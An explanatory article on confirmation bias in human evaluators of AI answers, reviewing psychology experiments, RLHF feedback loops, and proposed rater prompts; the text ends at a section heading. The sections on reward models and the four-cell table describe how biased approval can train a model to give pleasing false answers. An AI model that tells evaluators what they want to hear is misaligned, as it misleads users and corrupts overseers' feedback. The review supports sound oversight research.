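# Debiasing human evaluators against confirmation of their prior beliefs

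## Errors that agree with the evaluator, and how to measure their acceptance

Developers of AI systems rely on human evaluators (also called judges or raters) to tell them which answers are good, and the evaluators' own beliefs affect their verdicts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A congenial error is a wrong answer or faulty argument that agrees with what the evaluator already believed. Evaluators tend to accept congenial errors more readily than equally wrong answers that contradict their beliefs.

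Debiasing means changing how people judge so that they catch more of the errors that agree with their prior beliefs. Researchers have tried asking judges to imagine the same evidence pointing the other way, training them beforehand, hiding the conclusion from them, having them record their own answer first, and giving them two AI systems that argue for opposite answers. Much of the recent interest comes from work on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to check AI systems that know more than they do. Evaluators who cannot verify an answer directly must rely mostly on the arguments for it and their own prior beliefs. Whether a remedy works depends largely on what researchers measure, since an evaluator who rejects every answer will accept none of these errors.

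### How approvals become a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning language models, people first compare answers or mark them as good or bad. Developers then train a reward model to predict these judgments, and tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If evaluators approve a certain kind of false statement often enough, the reward model will give such statements high scores, and the tuning will push the language model towards making them.

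Accepted errors can also spread through labelled data. In pre-annotation, an AI system suggests a label, a person accepts or corrects it, and the result goes into a dataset. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which these datasets train the next generation of models, so errors that reviewers systematically accept become part of those models. The paper also cites earlier research in which errors from pre-annotation were systematic, while those made by people labelling alone were more random.

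Adding judges reduces random errors, but it can make a false claim more likely to be accepted when the claim fits what the judges already believe. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of accepting a particular false claim, and the judges err independently of one another. A majority of five will accept the claim about 16% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five less than 2% of the time. If all the judges are instead inclined to believe the claim, and each has a 70% chance of accepting it, a majority of five will accept it about 84% of the time and a majority of twenty-five about 98%. Agreement among the judges doesn't offer much reassurance either. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators may overstate the quality of the labels when the same suggestion influenced them all.

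A pool of judges with varied beliefs would do better, but only on topics where people disagree. When nearly everyone shares a misconception, it is hard to find judges who don't hold it.

The difference between random mistakes and a shared bias also matters for the reward model. Random mistakes are unrelated to any feature of the answer, so they mostly add noise. But if evaluators share a preference for answers they want to hear, the reward model can learn that preference, because it is trained to fit regularities in their verdicts. This is an inference from how the method works, and it doesn't establish how large the effect is in any given model.

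### Two kinds of prior belief

An evaluator's prior belief may be about the claim or about the AI. Someone convinced that the death penalty deters murder will be more inclined to accept an AI answer that agrees. A person with no idea how much carbon dioxide a company emitted in 2020 can still believe that the software reading the company's report is usually right, and any answer from the software fits that belief. The two beliefs can conflict, as when a judge trusts the AI but doubts the claim. They also call for different remedies. Removing the AI's name from an answer may reduce the influence of trust in AI, but it doesn't address a belief about the death penalty.

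Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of *Bias in the Loop*, studied how attitudes to AI relate to performance on a task with right answers. They had 2,784 online workers check ten greenhouse gas figures, presented as an AI's readings of tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, including the errors. Participants could accept a figure or flag it as wrong. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, and those attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. People who favoured automation accepted wrong figures more often, while sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall.

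In the preprint, the sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. Beck and colleagues call accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection. They scored people on seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones, so a person who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, and a person who accepted everything 43%. Part of the sceptics' advantage may therefore come from this mix rather than from being better at telling right figures from wrong ones. The researchers also didn't assign the participants' attitudes, so some other trait of sceptical people could account for the difference, though it remained after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The survey measured how favourably people regard AI, which is close to a belief that AI is usually right but not quite the same.

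A few examples may not be enough to shift such a belief. The researchers made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. They suggest that people either held beliefs about AI too firm for three examples to change or examined each table afresh, but the data don't show which. The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

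Nobody can assign attitudes, but a randomised experiment can vary what evaluators are told about the source of a score. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They varied whether the score was labelled as a human's or an AI's and, independently, whether it was too harsh or too lenient. According to *AI blind spot*, an account from Monash University, where one of the researchers works, the sample was more than 1,300 teachers, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed it came from an AI. Since the work and the error were the same under both labels, the difference must come from what the teachers believed about the source.

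### How a belief about the claim changes the reading of evidence

In the classic experiment on beliefs about a claim, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, picked 48 of 151 Stanford undergraduates, half supporters of capital punishment and half opponents, all with strong and consistent views. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which design went with which finding, so that neither side always had the better method. For each study, the student read a card with the result, then a card describing the method and criticisms of it, and rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

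Supporters rated the study in favour of deterrence 1.4 for convincingness on average, and the study against it −1.8. Opponents rated the same two studies −2.1 and 0.1, respectively. Ratings of how well the researchers had done their work followed the same pattern.

Guess and Coppock (2020) replicated this result in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which included the original design as one condition of a larger experiment, with 118 people online. In the original, supporters found the study that agreed with them more convincing by 3.2 points, and opponents by 2.2. In the replication, the gaps were 4.1 points for supporters and 2.2 for opponents.

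Lord and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion, that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points towards it, and opponents 1.7 points away from it. Guess and Coppock reproduced the pattern but dispute the conclusion, because the original experiment had no control condition. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both camps updated in the direction of the evidence. The *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* list eight corrections to the article, none of which changes a conclusion. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that genuine polarization occurs, but infrequently. The biased ratings are therefore much better established than the polarization, and people who mark down unwelcome evidence can still move with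 it. Because they can, a remedy might work, and a 1984 follow-up tried one using the same materials.

Lord and colleagues suggested that the ratings split because people take evidence that supports their views at face value and look for flaws in the rest. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested this by timing people as they read. They surveyed students' opinions on issues such as the death penalty, parental consent for abortion and hitting children. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated fourteen short arguments on a computer, one for each side of seven issues. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion, and the students were asked to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they thought it true.

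On five of the seven issues, people took significantly longer to read the argument against their view and rated it about half as strong as the argument for their view. The two exceptions were the execution of murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, which Edwards and Smith think were less familiar to the students. The researchers then gave the students three minutes to write down their thoughts about a conclusion, and those who disagreed with it wrote more refutations. In a second experiment, with 85 participants and one argument against the death penalty, people who disagreed with the argument and felt strongly about the issue wrote more refutations than people who disagreed just as much but felt less strongly. They also repeated the same objection in different words more often.

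On this account, evaluators deliberately look for flaws only when a conclusion is unwelcome. An error that agrees with their beliefs often gets through because they never examined it, rather than because they examined it and judged badly. Simply urging evaluators to be more critical could therefore fail, since they may apply the extra criticism to the unwelcome conclusions they already examine closely.

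Neither experiment measures how many mistakes people made, though, because there is no correct score for how convincing an invented study is. The ratings show that the two camps differ, but not who is wrong or by how much.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) showed that evaluators' beliefs can change which explanation method looks best. Participants had to predict a reading-comprehension model's answers, whether or not those answers were right. One model used a crude rule and chose the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurred. Without any explanation, participants predicted this model's answer 16% of the time and gave the correct answer 48% of the time, although they saw the model's answer after every question. The researchers then compared two ways of highlighting the words that had most influenced the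 model. With an accurate model, whose answers mostly matched what people expected, participants predicted 84% of answers using integrated gradients and 79% using plain gradients. With the crude model, the order reversed, to 58% and 69%. A study that tested only the accurate model would have favoured integrated gradients.

### When relying on a prior is rational

Evaluators can reasonably use what they already know, and Edwards and Smith partly defend their participants for doing so. Looking for a fallacy takes effort, which is worthwhile only when a fallacy is likely, and an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain one. Scientists likewise check their equipment after a surprising result and move on after an expected one. But Edwards and Smith acknowledge that this defence assumes people arrived at their prior beliefs sensibly, and that it cannot excuse counting one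 objection several times.

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say more exactly where legitimate use of a prior ends. In terms of odds it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds of a claim are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. An evaluator's prior belief should set the prior odds, and the bias occurs when that belief also changes their estimate of the likelihood ratio.

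Suppose an evaluator believes a claim with odds of 3 to 1, or 75% confidence, and then sees evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is false, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 2. The posterior odds are 3 to 2, so the evaluator should still believe the claim, but with 60% confidence. If believing the claim makes the evidence seem weak, and the evaluator reads it as neutral, confidence stays at 75%, an error of 15 percentage points. After five independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, the correct odds are 3 to 32, or about 9%, but the biased evaluator is still at 75%. People with different priors will converge as evidence accumulates if they read it correctly, but they may not if their priors determine the likelihood ratios they assign.

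Ratings like those of 1979 are harder to interpret because a surprising report can rationally lower one's opinion of its source. Suppose an evaluator is 75% confident in a claim, and a source reports that the claim is false. The evaluator gives the source an 80% chance of being perfectly reliable and a 20% chance of being no better than a coin toss. The report is nine times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so confidence in the claim should fall to 25%. The probability that the source is reliable should also fall, from 80% to about 67%. An evaluator who started at 25% on the claim should instead raise the probability that the source is reliable, to about 86%. The two evaluators now disagree about the source, though both have reasoned correctly. The first evaluator would make a mistake by using the new, lower opinion of the source to discount the same report. That would count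 the prior twice, changing the ratio from 1 to 9 into 1 to 5 and leaving confidence in the claim at 37.5% instead of 25%. A low rating for an uncongenial study is therefore compatible with sound reasoning, at least up to a point, but ratings alone cannot show where that point lies.

Even sound reasoning by evaluators can cause problems when their verdicts go into a training process. In the example with odds of 3 to 2, ten evaluators with the same prior and the same evidence would all accept the claim. To whoever collects the verdicts, this looks like ten pieces of support, although the only evidence anyone examined pointed against the claim. So it matters whether evaluators are asked what they believe, all things considered, or how good the argument is. Edwards and Smith asked how good the argument was, and their participants' beliefs still influenced the answers.

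### Counting in four cells

When the right answers are known, researchers can measure acceptance better than with ratings. They can sort the claims into four cells, by whether each claim is true and whether it agrees with the evaluator's prior belief, and count how many the evaluator accepts in each cell. The table assumes 50 claims per cell. Its first row shows an evaluator with a marked bias, and the other two show the same evaluator after two imaginary remedies.

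| Claims accepted, out of 50 | False, congenial | False, uncongenial | True, congenial | True, uncongenial | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 35 | 15 | 45 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Targeted remedy | 20 | 15 | 43 | 35 | 71.5% |
| General suspicion | 20 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 60% |

Accuracy is the number of false claims rejected plus the number of true claims accepted. Without a remedy, it is 15 + 35 + 45 + 30 = 125 out of 200.

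Both remedies cut the number of congenial errors accepted from 35 to 20, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only this number. But under the targeted remedy, the evaluator accepts only two fewer true congenial claims and five more true uncongenial ones, while under general suspicion it accepts fifteen fewer of each and becomes less accurate than before. Among congenial claims, the untreated evaluator accepts 90% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. General suspicion lowers these rates to 60% and 40%, which leaves the difference unchanged, so the evaluator rejects more congenial claims without getting better at telling true from false. The targeted remedy raises the difference to 46 points.

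One comparison in the table is particularly important for training. When the truth is unwelcome to the evaluator, an AI system can give the true answer or a false one that the evaluator would like to hear. Without a remedy, evaluators approve the true answer 30 times out of 50 and the false one 35 times, so training on their approval rewards the false answer. With the targeted remedy, they approve the true answer 35 times and the false one 20 times. General suspicion makes them approve both answers less often than they would without a remedy, but they still approve the false one more often, 20 times to 15.

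Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the four counts, because it depends on how many of the claims are false. The table assumes that half are. With the same acceptance rates within each cell, general suspicion would lower accuracy from 72.5% to 48% if one claim in ten were false, but raise it from 52.5% to 72% if nine in ten were. Suspicion would leave accuracy unchanged if about 55% of claims were false, which is slightly below the 57% of figures that were wrong in the tables Beck and colleagues scored. An experiment with many errors will make any procedure that raises suspicion look better, and most deployed systems are presumably wrong much less often.

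Researchers must therefore judge a remedy on all four cells. To do so, they need claims known to be true, claims known to be false, and a record of what each evaluator believed before seeing the material. If they test only false claims, they can't tell whether evaluators have become more discerning or just more suspicious. They need the record of prior beliefs because a fall in accepted errors could come entirely from the uncongenial ones, which evaluators were already inclined to reject.

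## Asking evaluators to consider the opposite

People look hard for flaws in unwelcome conclusions, so one remedy is to have them treat a welcome conclusion as though it were unwelcome. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this remedy in *Considering the opposite* (1984), five years after the original death penalty study. They proposed that several biases in social judgment come from people failing to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure they credited Francis Bacon with noticing first. If so, people who do consider those possibilities should judge with less bias.

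### The 1984 experiments

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants in all. The first reused the death penalty task from 1979 and compared two instructions, which the psychologist Tom Stafford quotes in *How to overcome bias*. One told participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence fairly. The other, which didn't mention fairness, told them to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study just as high or low "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue".

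Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that murder rates fell in states that adopted it. The second instruction has the supporter imagine that the same researchers compared the same states over the same years and found that murder rates rose. If comparing states now seems like a poor way to settle the question, it was also a poor way when the study found that rates fell.

According to Stafford, the people who tried to be fair showed the same bias as the participants in the original study. Those who considered the opposite no longer rated the study that agreed with them as better than the other one, and their views didn't become more extreme. Reports that views became more extreme are hard to interpret without a control group, as Guess and Coppock's work on the 1979 design showed, so the finding about ratings is more useful.

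The second experiment was about how people test a first impression of someone's personality. In the usual task of this kind, the experimenter gives participants a card describing, say, a typical extravert, and asks them to question another person to find out whether the description fits. The bias appears in the questions they choose. Someone who asks only what the other person enjoys about parties will hear extraverted answers even from a fairly shy person.

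Lord and colleagues also led people to consider the opposite without telling them to, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. In the personality task, this could mean describing the introvert as fully as the extravert. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

However, the groups were small. The 150 participants were spread over two experiments with at least two conditions each, so each condition had fewer than forty people on average, and the death penalty experiment split them further into supporters and opponents. With groups that small, it is hard to distinguish no bias from a modest amount. The finding that one instruction worked better than the other is therefore more secure than the finding that it removed the bias.

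### Motive or method

Stafford describes the first experiment as a test of two explanations of confirmation bias. The first is that people believe what they want to believe, so the cure is to make them want the truth. The second is that people already want the truth but don't ask the right questions, because they have trouble imagining that the world could be different from how they first saw it. The instruction to be fair addresses motivation, and the instruction to consider the opposite gives people a method. Only the second worked, so Stafford concludes that people had good intentions but lacked a strategy.

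Participants' wish to please the experimenters does not easily explain why the instruction to consider the opposite worked better than the fairness instruction. Lord and colleagues describe the fairness instruction as the more "demand-laden" of the two, meaning that it made the experimenters' hopes plainer, so it should have worked at least as well if participants were only being obliging. The other instruction may also have prompted some compliance, since asking people whether they would have given the same rating hints that the ratings ought to match. This is less of a concern for the version that relied on materials.

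The failure of the fairness instruction is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from. Participants may have thought they were already being fair, in which case the instruction wouldn't have changed their motives or anything else. Motives may also determine when people look for flaws without being asked. Edwards and Smith found that strong feelings lead people to produce more refutations, which is hard to explain by a lack of method alone. The two findings are compatible if strong feelings direct the search for flaws and an explicit question can redirect it. People writing instructions for evaluators don't need to settle the cause, because asking about the opposite case can help where asking for objectivity does nothing.

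### Equal treatment and accuracy

An evaluator who passes the 1984 test treats welcome and unwelcome evidence alike, but how many errors the evaluator accepts depends on the standard applied to both. An evaluator can become even-handed by applying to welcome claims the strict standard already used for unwelcome ones, or by applying the lenient standard to both. The table shows both cases for the imaginary evaluator from the previous section.

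| Claims accepted, out of 50 | False, congenial | False, uncongenial | True, congenial | True, uncongenial | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 35 | 15 | 45 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Strict standard for all claims | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 65% |
| Lenient standard for all claims | 35 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 60% |

In both lower rows, the bias is gone but accuracy has barely changed. Under the lenient standard, the evaluator accepts as many congenial errors as before. The strict standard leads the evaluator to accept twenty fewer congenial errors, but also fifteen fewer true congenial claims. We can't tell from the 1984 ratings which standard participants adopted, because the studies were invented and have no correct rating. If Edwards and Smith are right that people already examine unwelcome arguments closely, the strict standard is more likely, because the instruction asks them to examine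 congenial ones the same way.

Even-handedness may still be useful when verdicts are used to train a model. When the truth is unwelcome, an evaluator who hasn't been asked to consider the opposite approves a pleasing false answer more often than the true one, 35 times to 30. An even-handed evaluator approves the true answer more often, 30 times to 15 under the strict standard and 45 times to 35 under the lenient one. Once agreement with the evaluator's beliefs no longer affects the verdict, any remaining ability to tell true from false leads the evaluator to approve the true answer more often, however strict or lenient the standard.

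### How contrary reasons might work

People given the 1984 instruction imagine a different result, but in many later versions they list reasons why they might be wrong, which is a different task. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested listing reasons in 2000 in two studies of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just considered.

Mussweiler and colleagues explain the anchor's effect by selective accessibility, meaning that considering a number makes knowledge consistent with it easier to recall. Someone who wonders whether an old car could be worth 5,000 euros will think of features that would justify that price, such as the new tyres and low mileage. When the same person then estimates the car's value, those features are easier to recall than the rust, and the estimate comes out too high. Listing reasons why the number is inappropriate should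 make the neglected knowledge easier to recall. In the first study, conducted with experts in a real-world setting, listing arguments against the anchor reduced its effect.

An AI answer could affect a rater in much the same way as the number. A rater who reads a plausible answer thinks of reasons it could be true, and more reasons come to mind if the rater already believed it. This is an analogy, though a close one when the answer is itself a number.

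In the second study, the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite were additive, meaning that neither changed the size of the other. If the same holds for evaluators, considering the opposite would offset their bias without removing it. Suppose agreement with a belief raises a rater's confidence in an answer by 20 percentage points and listing contrary reasons lowers it by 10. A biased rater would then end up 10 points too confident instead of 20, but an unbiased rater would end up 10 points too doubtful. Listing contrary reasons would therefore make careful raters, as well as careless ones, more doubtful of correct answers.

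*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, describes two other, less encouraging mechanisms. People who face an opposing possibility may settle on a position between it and their own view, or the exercise may make them feel less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Either would make judgments more moderate whether or not the original judgment was right, and this will look like an improvement where the bias consists of extreme judgments.

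The mechanisms would affect true claims differently. In the table, the untreated evaluator accepts 35 of 50 false congenial claims and 45 of 50 true ones. Suppose that searching for contrary reasons reveals a decisive flaw in 60% of the false claims the evaluator would otherwise have accepted, and produces a mistaken objection to 20% of the true ones. The evaluator then accepts 14 false claims and 36 true ones, and accuracy on congenial claims rises from 60% to 72%. If the exercise only makes the evaluator unsure, so that 40% of the claims they would have accepted of each kind fall below the threshold for acceptance, they accept 21 false claims and 27 true ones, and accuracy falls from 60% to 56%.

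### Too many reasons

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that asking people for more contrary reasons can strengthen the bias it is meant to reduce. People who have to produce many contrary reasons find the task difficult, and they take the difficulty as evidence for their own view. They seem to infer that more reasons would have come to mind if there were much to be said against it.

If someone who knows a subject well can't find an objection, that is some evidence that no good one exists. But difficulty finding objections is misleading when it results from the number requested, since almost anyone will run out of reasons before the tenth. It also misleads people who don't know enough to see what is wrong, and evaluators of advanced AI systems will often be in that position. A rater who shares a common misconception may be unable to name even one reason against it, and could end up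 more confident than before.

One way around the problem is to supply reasons for the opposite view. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert studied people who had read about a research study and then learned that it was invented. Such people often keep the belief they formed from it. For counter-explanation, a technique that goes back to work by Anderson, they asked participants to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis and gave them one as an example. For what they call counter-speech, they provided three arguments and asked participants to spend time considering them and to think of others. They also tried a form of awareness training, which belongs with the courses in the next section.

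A follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction*, reports that counter-speech and awareness training outperform another of Anderson's techniques, in which people write plausible explanations for both hypotheses before they read anything. So asking people to come up with the opposing case unaided may not be the most effective approach. If the arguments are supplied, someone else has to write them, and for AI answers that could be another AI system.

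### Results on other tasks

Later researchers have mostly applied the strategy to other biases instead of repeating the 1984 experiments. Guess and Coppock's replication of the 1979 study varied the evidence people read, not the instructions they followed, so it doesn't test the strategy. The 1984 result seems to have no direct replication of comparable size, and the claim that the bias disappeared still rests largely on data from the original participants.

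The effects in newer work are smaller. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor, and some of them also considered the opposite. Those who did rated the supplier 5.75 for cost on average, compared with 6.21 for those who didn't. They put the likelihood of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74%. These differences are 0.33 and 0.31 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. Ratings of service didn't differ significantly.

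Even the positive results are fragile. The test statistics, 1.95 and 1.77, are significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which assumes that the instruction could not have raised the ratings. In the usual two-sided test, differences this large would arise by chance just over 5% and about 8% of the time, so neither is significant. Lower ratings also aren't necessarily more accurate.

Wason's rule-discovery task has a right answer, which makes it easier to measure whether considering the opposite helps. People see three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and try to find the rule behind them by proposing other sequences and learning whether these fit. Many guess a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and propose only sequences that obey it. The answer is always yes, so they never discover that the real rule is broader, for example any increasing numbers. *Thinking in opposites improves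 hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* found that participants trained to use opposites solved the task significantly more often.

This is better evidence for the method than a change in ratings, because the participants gave more correct answers. But people do well in this task by devising tests, and the experimenter answers each test truthfully and at once. A rater who thinks of a possible flaw in an AI answer still has to find out whether it is real. The benefit is likely to be smaller where checking is slow or impossible.

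### Tests with people judging AI advice

Few studies have given the prompt to people judging AI advice, and those that have mostly asked what people thought of it. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) built a prototype for ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, where an AI system already marked suspicious spots in the retinal images that doctors screen for diabetic damage. In the prototype, the doctor first examines the image without the marks and enters a diagnosis, and the next step depends on whether that diagnosis matches the AI's.

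If the doctor finds nothing and the AI finds something, the prototype shows the AI's finding so the doctor can consider whether they missed it. Bach and colleagues call this step "consider the opposite". If neither finds anything, a banner shows that the AI found nothing either. The designers added it because doctors had felt comforted when the AI's negative result matched their own.

If a doctor and an AI system both miss the same disease, the doctor will therefore see a reassuring message. This is a realistic danger because the AI checks only for signs of diabetic eye disease, not for conditions such as glaucoma or tumours. Bach and colleagues also observed that doctors spent less time on images the AI had labelled green, even though the doctors knew how few symptoms it checks.

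Any prompt that appears only when the evaluator and the AI disagree will miss errors they share. On a yes-or-no question, they always agree when both are wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 questions out of 100, and the evaluator is wrong on 20% of questions, independently of the AI. Then the evaluator shares 2 of the AI's 10 errors, and the prompt appears on the other 8. If a common misconception leads the evaluator to share 6 of the 10, the prompt appears on only 4. Training the AI on evaluators' approval could increase this overlap, which would make the prompt miss more errors.

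With numerical estimates, an evaluator and an AI can also disagree slightly while both being wrong in the same direction. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathologists working with AI, defines false confirmation as a case where the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's estimate both differ from the truth by more than five percent, in the same direction. If the true value is 40%, for instance, a pathologist's estimate of 55% and an AI's estimate of 60% meet the definition. A prompt that appeared only when the two estimates were ten points apart would not appear in this case.

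A disagreement prompt pushes the evaluator towards the AI's answer, which may be wrong. Two of the six ophthalmologists who tried the prototype distrusted the AI because it mistook harmless pigment for damage, and the prompt would often make them reconsider a correct diagnosis. Four of the six still thought considering the opposite would be the most helpful of the prototype's three strategies for making sure they missed nothing. They also worried about time because patient numbers were growing. Bach and colleagues recorded these opinions but did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

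Hansen and Lind's *When Experts and Students Disagree*, a student project from the same university, tested a chatbot that predicts how stroke patients will recover, with and without a reminder to consider the full range of possible outcomes. Of the ten students who used both versions, six noticed no difference. Nine said the chatbot's prediction had made them rethink their own prognosis, but six of those nine hadn't formed one, so they had no initial view to consider the opposite of. One student reported trusting the prediction blindly.

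Three neurologists also tried it. All liked being asked to stop and double-check, none changed an answer, and two said it made them more confident. The prediction model was right in 61% of test cases. Thirteen people are far too few for firm conclusions, and the project didn't count how often participants accepted errors. Still, if people treat a brief reflection as a check they have passed, we would expect them to gain confidence without changing their answers, as these two did.

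Larger experiments have tested related remedies. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) recruited 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States and gave them four scenarios, each designed to provoke a well-known bias, such as reluctance to abandon a project that has already cost a lot. One group saw AI advice that encouraged them to reflect, while other groups saw ordinary AI advice, had to click to see it, or had none. AI could reduce biases, but the effect depended on the design of the AI and on the bias. None of the four biases was confirmation bias, and the AI was meant to improve people's decisions, whereas evaluators judge the AI itself. Ha and Kim studied confirmation bias towards an AI system and its explanations in an experiment with four debiasing conditions, and found that giving users information beforehand reduced the bias.

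### A prompt for raters of AI answers

The proposed wording in the table combines the 1984 question with a request for a single reason. It is based on the findings above, but nobody has tested the combination.

| What the rater reads | The step it is meant to change |
|---|---|
| Suppose this answer had reached the opposite conclusion, with reasoning and sources of the same quality. What would you have objected to? Does that objection apply here too? | Setting the standard of proof, which tends to be lower for congenial answers |
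| Now suppose you learn tomorrow that this answer is wrong. Write down the most likely mistake and the sentence that contains it. One is enough. | Searching for flaws, which people often skip when they like the conclusion |
| Check that sentence against a source, or work it out yourself. | Weighing the objection, so that the verdict depends on a finding and not on a feeling of doubt |
| Give your verdict on the basis of the check. Having trouble thinking of a mistake tells you little about whether the answer is right, and thinking of one doesn't make the answer wrong. | Drawing the conclusion, where difficulty can pass for proof and suspicion for insight |

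Suppose an AI answer says that the death penalty deters murder because murders fell in one state after it brought the penalty back. A rater who agrees may see nothing wrong with this argument. If the answer had said that the penalty doesn't deter murder because murders rose in that state, the same rater would probably object that one state proves little and that policing may also have changed. Both objections apply to the original answer too. A rater who sees this can reject the argument and still believe the conclusion, if the form has a separate place for each.

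The first question works badly when an answer has no natural opposite. A company's emissions, for example, might be 4,200 tonnes or any other number, and the rater's only prior belief is that the software is usually right. In that case, it is better to ask whether the rater would accept the figure from an unfamiliar source. Asking for a likely mistake still makes sense, and may direct attention to the digits or the units. It will help less with errors that require specialised knowledge, like those involving the reporting rules in Beck and colleagues' experiment, because a rater who doesn't know a rule is unlikely to suspect that the AI has broken it.

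The instruction to check a particular sentence resembles one researchers have already given raters. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), raters had 20 minutes per question and were told to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer that they hadn't yet investigated. Without such a step, the prompt to consider the opposite could easily make evaluators suspicious in general.

Raters should see the prompt whether or not they agree with the AI. Showing it on every answer would slow them down, and they may stop reading it. Bach and colleagues recommend using such techniques periodically, mainly so that experts feel less like the software is constantly correcting them. If developers show the prompt on randomly chosen answers, it will appear on some where the rater and the AI agree. The other answers provide a comparison group, so developers could count all four cells with and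 without the prompt.

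## Training evaluators before they judge

Training is supposed to give evaluators a habit they apply without a reminder, whereas a prompt has to appear every time they need it. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that analysts whose job is to weigh uncertain evidence showed less bias on reasoning puzzles after a training session of about 40 minutes. The experiment had no untrained group, though, so an earlier field study provides better evidence that training causes such improvements.

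### An experiment with national risk analysts

National risk analysts estimate the likelihood and harm of disasters such as floods and pandemics. Heerma van Voss and colleagues ran their experiment in autumn 2022, at the concluding conference for the analysts behind one European country's national risk assessment. Of the 71 analysts who took part, 56 completed usable questionnaires both before and after the training. The sample covered between 50% and 60% of the country's national risk analysts. For comparison, 118 master's students on risk-related courses received the same tests and training. Their English was about as good as the analysts', but they were twenty years younger on average, and 10% of them already knew about cognitive biases, compared with 47% of the analysts.

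The questionnaires measured confirmation bias with two kinds of puzzle. One comes from Wason's card selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right choice is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the A and the 4, even though nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

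The other kind of puzzle is about causes. Someone bakes a good cake using margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and thinks the honey made the difference. Keeping the margarine and brown flour but going back to sugar is a more informative test than baking another cake with honey, because if the sugar cake is just as good, the honey wasn't the reason. The researchers used everyday puzzles like these and wrote others about national risks such as floods and terrorism. A participant's score was the share of their answers that were biased.

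The training began with a scripted 15-minute lecture on biases. After a break, the participants worked together through Carter Racing, a business-school case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In the case, a racing team must decide whether to compete on a cold day, although its engine has failed in several earlier races. If the team looks only at the races with failures, temperature doesn't seem to matter. Comparing those races with the ones without failures shows that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. The participants answered the second questionnaire straight after the case.

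Both groups improved by about the same amount. The published test statistics imply that bias fell by roughly 0.35 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Neither group came close to eliminating the bias. Even at their lowest, average bias scores were about 35% for the analysts and 45% for the students. The analysts were less biased than the students throughout, on the everyday puzzles as well as those about risk. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had predicted that the analysts would be less biased only in their own field. The difference remained after they controlled for age, education, work experience and previous knowledge of biases.

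The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training. People may do better on puzzles the second time because they have seen similar ones. The researchers varied which of the two question sets participants answered first, which controls for differences in difficulty but not for practice. Participants had also just heard a lecture on biases, so they could have worked out which answers the researchers wanted.

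Heerma van Voss and colleagues also report that people who started with more bias improved more. That would happen even if the training did nothing, because some of the worst first scores are due to bad luck that doesn't repeat. Luck probably played a large part here, since the two sets of risk puzzles had reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.52, where 1 would mean no random error in the scores.

### Games, videos and feedback

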